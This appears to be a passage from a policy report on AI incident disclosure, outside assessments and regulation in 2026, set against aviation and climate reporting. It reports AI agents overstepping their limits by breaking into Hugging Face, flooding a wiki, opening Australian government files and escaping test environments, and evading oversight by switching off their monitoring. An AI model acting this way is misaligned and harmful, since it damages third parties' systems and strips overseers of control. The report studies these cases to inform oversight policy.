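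Time also limits outside investigations. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate on site for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators' own report.

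The four assessments at OpenAI mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. As thezvi observes, none of them is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. No assessor has announced that it will check a company's Hiroshima report either.

### What an assessor found

Outside checking can find weaknesses in a company's argument, as METR's work under its earlier agreement shows. Anthropic's Risk Report from February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

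METR then read both the public and private versions of the August report. The public version put the speed-up from AI in Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

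The public sentence wasn't false, because it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have left readers more confident than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody could have made this judgement from the public version alone.

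The public now has to trust METR, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the company. Once METR's embedded team publishes under its narrower redaction rules, readers should be able to see how much Anthropic needs to hide.

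### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Outside assessors can test what a company reports, but they may never hear about an embarrassing event that the company keeps to itself. OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best evidence on whether firms voluntarily disclose such events and what happens to firms that do.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role five days later. In early September, outside researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had filled a neglected German wiki with about 17,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

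OpenAI's explanation was that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already described. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. That was true, but OpenAI had thought its earlier examples worth publishing and could have added this one.

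OpenAI announced its own standard on 16 September. It promised to report unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to public use. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, an incident wouldn't have to harm anyone or be part of a pattern to qualify. OpenAI published six new cases the same day, none with serious consequences. By 16 October it had published 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

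OpenAI was slower to tell one of the victims. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face case, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, admitted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that the company should have been much quicker. He said it now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident about what happened, but he set no deadline.

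Official scrutiny followed. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within weeks. Both had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

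California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company trained and tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents but told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger number is not limited to successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

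### Did candour get them into trouble?

On a pessimistic reading, officials are using companies' honesty against them. In his suit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites the company's own October disclosure that its agents had managed to switch off monitoring, and its research report on how hard its more capable models are to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A lawyer at another developer might well conclude that publishing less is safer. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found.

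But the suit also concerns what OpenAI allegedly left out. The difference between 27 and 80 hurts the company because it published so little of what it knew. Had it published every case, California would have had more evidence of the failures but less reason to accuse it of deception. The main events also became public, or probably would have, without OpenAI disclosing them. Hugging Face had announced its break-in, and anyone could read the wiki's edit history.

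The subpoenas and the lawsuit also provide the forum that a Hiroshima report lacks. California is seeking changes to the company's conduct and a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation it proves. On this reading, the scrutiny is a sign that disclosure works, because published cases gave officials specific questions to ask.

Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody outside knows about. Publishing it would do the company 10 units of harm through bad press and legal trouble. If the company stays silent and the story comes out anyway, the harm is 25 units, because the company also looks dishonest. Silence therefore does the company less expected harm unless the chance that the story comes out is above 10/25, or 40 per cent.

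On this reasoning, the best evidence of candour is the disclosure of failures inside a company's own systems that outsiders would almost certainly never have discovered. For example, OpenAI reported that its agents had disabled monitoring, and in its August Risk Report Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it revised its past assessment of the risk. Companies do sometimes publish things they would hide if they acted purely out of self-interest, perhaps because they value a reputation for honesty or because their staff insist.

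Neither disclosure was entirely spontaneous. Anthropic had already committed to publishing Risk Reports, and OpenAI had made its promise only after outsiders exposed the wiki. Standing commitments seem to lead companies to disclose information they might not have thought to announce on their own.

OpenAI's disclosures did not slow after the autumn subpoenas, which is some evidence that scrutiny was not yet silencing the company. The count rose from 19 in mid-October to 27 a month later. However, the two numbers come from different counters, possibly using different definitions, and OpenAI was under pressure to show that it was keeping its promise. It may also have become more guarded in other ways. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI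 for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general.

The effect on other firms is harder to observe, because outsiders can't see when a company decides to say nothing. In the first Hiroshima round, Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detailed answers than they could have. Legal caution could explain this, but these firms also had more documents to link to, so it isn't strong evidence that they held back out of fear.

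Published counts are a poor guide to which company is safest. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity. Suppose that Alder, one of the two invented developers, has 20 incidents in a year, finds 16 of them and publishes all 16. Birch has 40, finds ten and publishes two. A newspaper that compared the published totals would report that Alder had eight times as many incidents as Birch, when it had half as many, and Alder's directors would question their spending on monitoring.

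The same thing can happen with a Hiroshima report. If a hospital treats Tarn's admission about holiday cover as a warning and a competitor's "multi-level review" as a clean record, Tarn will write more vaguely next year.

### Ways to protect honest firms, and what they cost

Governments and firms could make honesty cheaper or silence more expensive. The table continues the example above, with invented costs for each measure.

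| Measure | Cost of disclosing | Cost if a hidden incident comes out | Disclosure pays if the chance of that is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Confidential channel | 2 | 25 | 8% |
| Legal protection for prompt disclosure | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Duty to report, with a fine for silence | 10 | 50 | 20% |

Embedded assessors would work on the last column from the other side, by raising the chance that a hidden incident comes out.

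Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting channel. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed identifying details and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots can trust the system partly because NASA has no power to punish them.

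AI developers would find it harder than pilots to stay anonymous, because the United States has many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If a bulletin described an agent that escaped from a test environment and spent days inside another firm's servers, most people in the industry would guess whose it was. Reports would also come from companies, whereas an airline pilot can report a mistake without asking the airline's lawyers. A closer copy of the aviation system would let individual engineers report to a body that could not fine the company or tell it who had reported.

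In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, agreed to share information confidentially with one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) states that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but doesn't describe any of them.

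The Forum wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from formal reports to governments. It argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or lost business, and that joining a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a duty to report. Near misses and early warning signs would mostly go through voluntary channels, while governments would receive reports only of events that meet a precise definition. The Forum warns that too many trivial reports could otherwise hide the serious ones.

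This argument calls for caution because the firms making it would have to file the reports, but officials who have to read thousands of minor notices would probably agree with some of it. The larger drawback of the channel is that six competitors could learn from a near miss while customers, researchers and the public heard nothing. If OpenAI had shared the wiki episode only with other members, they might have improved their safeguards, but the wiki's users still wouldn't have known who was filling it with posts.

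The Forum also wants deadlines long enough for proper analysis, and warns that hurried reports will be unreliable. But as the Australian case shows, a government whose files an agent has opened may want to know at once, even if the company can't yet explain how it happened. Lehane acknowledged that countries differ on this. A two-stage rule would meet both needs by requiring a short notice to the victim within a day or two and a fuller account some weeks later.

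Legal protection could be narrow or broad. Narrow protection would stop officials from using information a company disclosed promptly as evidence against it, but they could still investigate the event in other ways. Under that rule, California could have sued over the Hugging Face break-in, which another company had reported, but couldn't have quoted OpenAI's account of how its agents disabled monitoring. Broad protection would waive penalties for the incident itself, as aviation regulators do for many honest mistakes.

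Either kind of protection could help companies that don't deserve it. A developer that cut corners on security could publish an account of a break-in the day after it happened and claim protection, leaving the victim to pay for the damage. A sensible law would exclude deliberate or reckless conduct and keep the victim's right to compensation. But each exception makes the protection less certain, and a company's lawyers will advise silence if they can't tell in advance whether it applies.

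Employees can correct a false report, so they may need protection more than companies do. OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, reportedly over how they had shared information while collaborating with outsiders. thezvi points out that, whether or not the company was right, the firings may discourage others from talking to assessors. A law that let staff speak to an approved assessor about safety without their employer's permission would directly address this, at some risk to trade secrets.

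Requiring all firms to report would address the problem of comparing Alder with Birch. Publishing an incident would no longer single out the honest firm, and a firm that reported nothing would look suspicious. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that American transparency laws didn't cover events like the wiki episode, so he would extend those laws. OpenAI also supports legal reporting requirements, perhaps partly because other developers would then have to report too.

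A firm can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI found the Australian breach by having AI systems search 50 petabytes of records and flag material for people to examine. A developer that keeps few records and never searches them could obey a reporting law and have nothing to report. Rules that punish firms for concealing known incidents could even give firms more reason not to look for them. A reporting duty would therefore need to specify how long developers must keep records of what their agents do and how often they must search them, and someone outside the company would have to check that they complied.

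## Does voluntary reporting lead to binding common standards or delay them?

Some governments require AI developers to report, under laws that grew out of documents the companies first published voluntarily. California had an enforceable law a little over two years after a company published the first safety framework. The Hiroshima reports haven't led to any law so far, and the US federal government has mostly kept to voluntary arrangements.

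### From company policy to law

METR introduced the idea of a published safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published an early one that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the February 2025 deadline and still not published one.

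The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out only broad duties for the most capable models, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, supplies the detail. While independent experts were still drafting the Code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared its third draft with what leading companies had already committed to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the result as a great deal of alignment.

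A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. But it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act, and may face more requests for information, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). This is close to the "penalty default" that Sabel and Zeitlin recommend, because not signing is less comfortable for the developer than signing.

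In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required audits and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". A less strict successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and makes those frameworks enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

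New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California does and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American requirement for yearly independent audits. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, which would make their rules a national standard in practice.

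### What the laws kept

The table compares the voluntary documents with the four sets of rules.

| Element | Voluntary documents | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic from 2023, then most Seoul signatories | All four require one |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company still sets its own |
| Holding back a model that isn't safe enough | Promised at Seoul, and by Anthropic until February 2026 | The state laws add no such duty. EU signatories must hold back a model if they judge its risks unacceptable |
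| Outside checks | At the company's discretion | California and New York ask whether a developer used them. The EU code normally requires outside testers, with exceptions. Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Telling officials about serious incidents | Not part of the Seoul commitments | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and 2 to 15 days in the EU, with shorter limits in the states for imminent danger |

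Legislators copied the frameworks' documentation requirements but mostly left out the promise to stop if the risk is unacceptable. A Californian developer must describe its thresholds and consider whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model. Deploying despite a bad result breaks the law only if the developer's own framework ruled that out. The EU code does contain a promise to stop, but each developer defines what counts as acceptable.

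The laws did add a few things that companies hadn't offered at Seoul, including the incident deadlines. California, Illinois and the EU also protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. New York's bill had similar protections, but legislators removed them before it became law.

The EU code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Developers must describe the allocation in their frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. The Hiroshima questionnaire similarly asks who decides and who is finally accountable, but developers face no penalty for giving the OECD a vague answer, whereas signatories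 to the code may have to explain one to the Commission.

CSIS found that the rules agree on how to govern a model much more than on which models and dangers to cover. American state laws concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. For example, Californian officials placed the Hugging Face break-in below their reporting threshold, while Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under EU law. Herbosch also warns that future incidents may not be.

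The laws also cover different numbers of models. The EU's strictest rules normally start at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and the state laws start at 10²⁶. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold and about 15 more between the two. The real numbers are probably larger, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it wrote a framework to comply with California's law.

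### When firms write the rule they have to follow

Making a company's own safety framework enforceable can make it less precise. Suppose Alder, the invented developer with a 1 per cent limit on successful biological attacks, writes that limit into its Californian framework. If it later releases a model on which 3 per cent of those attacks succeed, it risks a $1 million fine. If it instead writes that it "takes test results into account when making deployment decisions", it can release the same model and stay within the law. Its lawyers will suggest the vaguer wording, so the law discourages the precise promises that made voluntary frameworks useful.

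Anthropic's decision to comply with SB 53 through a separate, thinner document fits this pattern. The law's fine is probably too small to deter a company that badly wants to release a model. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation equaled about 26 minutes of revenue.

Google's handling of one release shows how much discretion a company keeps even when the wording of its commitment is fairly clear. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's organisation asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep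 Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

More specific laws would help. New York has moved in that direction, and auditors in Illinois will at least check whether a developer followed its framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the frameworks and audits there both start in January 2028. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year earlier.

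Enforcement has begun in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its powers over the most capable models in August 2026 and has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. Answering is mandatory, unlike in a Hiroshima report. But three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation, the amount in the state's older consumer protection law and far below the maximum in SB 53.

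### Voluntary schemes that stayed voluntary

The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 said they would keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody had the job of monitoring the commitments. Researchers later scored the companies on public evidence, and the average score was 53 per cent.

A binding duty followed the voluntary one three months after the first companies signed, when President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress hasn't replaced it. The order's main lasting effect is its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the state laws adopted.

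Since then the federal government has done more to stop state laws than to write its own. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. That December an executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. In late September 2026, leaders of AI companies met Trump in Washington to endorse an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

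The "voluntary framework" of June 2026 is the clearest case of a government considering a mandatory rule and then adopting a voluntary one. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then studied an order that would have required such models to go through a process before release. The order it issued in June lets companies give the government early access but doesn't require them to.

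The administration opposed AI regulation anyway, so this can't be blamed on voluntary reporting. The government also had other ways to compel companies. On 12 June it used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them until July. OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) therefore describes these arrangements as a licensing system in practice.

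This arrangement has the weaknesses of both voluntary and compulsory rules. Companies can't know in advance what the government will demand, and the public can't see what was tested or agreed. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Hiroshima reports have other weaknesses, but they are available to the public.

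### Amodei's bill and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

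David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that an industry is shaping regulation to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors.

Sacks is partly right. Anthropic has METR's staff working inside the company, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would force its rivals to pay for something Anthropic already does. Large firms can also absorb such costs more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would most hurt the companies that are furthest ahead in using AI to build AI, including Anthropic. A bill can limit the harm to small firms through exemptions. The state laws, for example, reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

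Supporters of voluntary reporting could fairly describe the same facts as an example of their theory, in which a company adopts a practice, finds it tolerable, and then wants its competitors to be bound by it. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that CSIS counts among the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and that didn't include security measures for model weights. By late 2026 Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop a training run. The incidents of that year probably did more to change his mind than any experience with reports, and Congress hasn't acted on either proposal.

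### Would stricter laws have come without the reports?

The history of California's two bills supports both sides. A critic can say that the legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, and that company frameworks then offered a softer model for its replacement. A supporter can reply that only the softer bill became law. CSIS leans towards the supporters, because the most burdensome state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

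CSIS also doubts that the influence ran only from companies to governments, because the same people worked on the rules in different places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani of the transparency index worked on both the EU code and California's policy report. The same few companies also lobbied in each place. The rules may therefore be similar because a small community wrote all of them.

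Illinois is some evidence that modest first laws don't prevent stricter ones from following. New York and California both removed mandatory audits from their bills under pressure, and Illinois made them law less than a year later, with Anthropic's support and over the objections of the trade group TechNet. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, expects audits to return there under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

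The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduce people's support for strict regulation, but they measured attitudes, not whether laws were passed. Other industries have longer records, and two cases show what can happen over a decade or more.

In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. The Commission accepted the promise in place of a law and said it would legislate if the industry failed. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU passed a binding limit of 130 grams, backed by fines and fully in effect from 2015. By 2015 the official average was about 120 grams.

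| Period | Fall in official emissions | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2008, mostly under the promise | 32 grams | 2.5 grams |
| 2008 to 2015, mostly under the law | 34 grams | 4.9 grams |

The voluntary promise therefore delayed a law by roughly a decade, but it also made the law easier to pass because the industry had clearly missed its own target. The figures somewhat overstate the law's effect. Carmakers got better at performing well in the official test, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to about 42 per cent in 2015. Fuel prices and the recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars.

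By contrast, voluntary online privacy schemes in the United States did not lead to a general privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for one in 2000, but its new chairman dropped the request the following year, and Congress passed none in the next two decades. In *Many Failures* (2011), Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, found that companies tended to set up voluntary schemes when they faced the threat of legislation and to let them fade once the threat had passed. One group of companies that sold personal information started a scheme in 1997 and closed it in 2001. A change of government and the attacks of September 2001 would have made a privacy law less likely anyway, so self-regulation is only part of the explanation.

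The carmakers had a single numerical target, a fixed deadline, and an authority ready to legislate if they missed it. The privacy schemes had none of these, and neither does the Hiroshima framework, though the Seoul commitments did have a deadline.

### How close the Hiroshima questions are to EU law

In June 2026 the French safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and code. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 per cent of the questions refer to something the EU rules also cover, and 58 per cent of those align strongly or partially. About 46 per cent of all the questions therefore align at least partially, or about 14 questions if CeSIA counted the form's 31 numbered ones.

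The percentages also measure only how much of the questionnaire appears in EU law, not how much of EU law appears in the questionnaire. A form that asked only "Do you have a safety framework?" would score 100 per cent on the first measure and close to nothing on the second.

Complying with EU law makes voluntary reporting easier more than reporting makes compliance easier. A company can reuse evidence it gathered for the Commission in its Hiroshima report to the OECD, which makes the report less work to write. But if it has only filed a report, it still has nearly all its EU work to do, and the OECD warns on its register that taking part doesn't count as complying with any other framework.

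Companies seem to treat the law as the common reference point. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* summarises a UNESCO study of 2,972 companies, which found that 13 per cent publicly claim to follow a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent, or about 200 companies, name the EU AI Act. Only 44 organisations have ever filed a Hiroshima report. The two numbers measure different things, since a company can name a law in one sentence of an annual report.

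*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains how EU rules could spread without other governments adopting them. If one set of test results and documents satisfies regulators in several countries, a company will prefer to produce only that set. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI, because those with their own AI industries may want their own tests. The OECD could have some influence through its technical definitions. Christoph notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents seeks to match the OECD's common incident reporting format, which is separate from the Hiroshima questionnaire.

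### Which countries take part

The Hiroshima process's Friends Group had 57 countries and one region as members in January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues. By March it had 66 countries and regions, along with 38 partner organisations (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Its action plan for the year consists of voluntary activities, such as workshops, training and studies of how the Hiroshima framework fits with national rules. Japan, Singapore and the Korean preparatory school that files reports are leading those studies.

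Bogen and colleagues name the 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations couldn't file: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They are unsure about Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which may qualify through the EU. Indonesia and Thailand are applying to join the OECD, which would make their companies eligible.

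Version 2.0 doesn't seem to have changed this. The OECD's pilot rules still required filers to be based in an eligible jurisdiction, and none of the 60 reports published by the end of November 2026 comes from the 13 countries. The filers are based in 11 countries, and just over half of the reports come from Japan and the United States.

Chinese developers are missing because China isn't a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI and hasn't signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI, so companies based there can't file. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did sign the Seoul commitments, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. But METR's list of 12 published company frameworks contains none from China. Developers there must register their services and undergo security reviews, so they report mainly to their own government.

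The G7 hasn't used the reports as a step towards common rules either. In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit, urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the leaders instead cited the process that month as a way to build trust so that more businesses would adopt AI, and in December G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand.

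Standards bodies could turn the reports into something more widely used, but there is no public sign that they have. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, 14 months before the OECD launched the questionnaire. Several of the first filers cited existing standards in their answers, so the standards have influenced the reports rather than the reverse. ISO and the IEC may well draw on the reports in future, since many filers employ people who sit on their committees, but it would be hard to tell whether an idea came from the reports or from those experts' own knowledge.

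### The climate precedent

Climate reporting is the best example of a voluntary disclosure scheme that became an international standard. In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Its members came mostly from banks, insurers, investors, large companies and accounting firms. In June 2017 they recommended 11 disclosures, covering how a company governs climate risk, how the risk affects its strategy, how it manages the risk, and what figures and targets it uses.

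The Task Force's recommendations were voluntary. In its last status report, published in October 2023, it found that 58 per cent of the companies it reviewed had made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, up from 18 per cent for 2020. Only 4 per cent had made all 11.

By then several governments had stopped relying on voluntary reporting. Britain required its largest listed companies to follow the recommendations or explain why they hadn't, for financial years starting from January 2021. New Zealand passed a mandatory reporting law the same year. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards more than 140 jurisdictions already required, set up a board for sustainability reporting. In June 2023 the board published a climate standard, IFRS S2, that incorporated all of the Task Force's recommendations. The Task Force had then finished its work and disbanded.

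A published standard still needs governments to adopt it. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the board's standards, were using them in some other way, or were finalising steps to introduce them. The United States was not moving toward adoption. Its securities regulator approved its own climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later.

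The Task Force took six years to go from recommendations to a standard. If the Hiroshima framework, launched in February 2025, moved at the same speed, it would lead to an international standard in early 2031. It would probably take longer, because climate reporting had several advantages.

| | Climate reporting | AI safety reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Common measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gas, with an accounting method dating from 2001 | None |
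| Readers with money at stake | Investors and lenders who could lose money | A few business customers, who care about only some of the risks |
| Authority that could compel reports | Stock market regulators in most large economies | The EU and a few American states |
| Body to write the standard | The IFRS Foundation, with its existing users | Several bodies, none of them in charge |
| People to check the reports | Auditors already in the companies | A handful of specialists, with access that the developers decide |

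Regulators also found it easy to add climate disclosures to the annual reports that listed companies already had to publish, and for which their directors were already accountable. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private companies, with no such report to extend, when they built models that alarmed governments.

IFRS S2 requires companies to disclose their emissions but doesn't limit them. A coal company can comply and still burn more coal every year. Governments that wanted emissions to fall had to use other laws, such as carbon taxes and emission limits for cars. An AI standard built the same way would require every developer to publish its thresholds, but it would let Alder keep its threshold at 1 per cent and Birch keep its threshold at 5 per cent.
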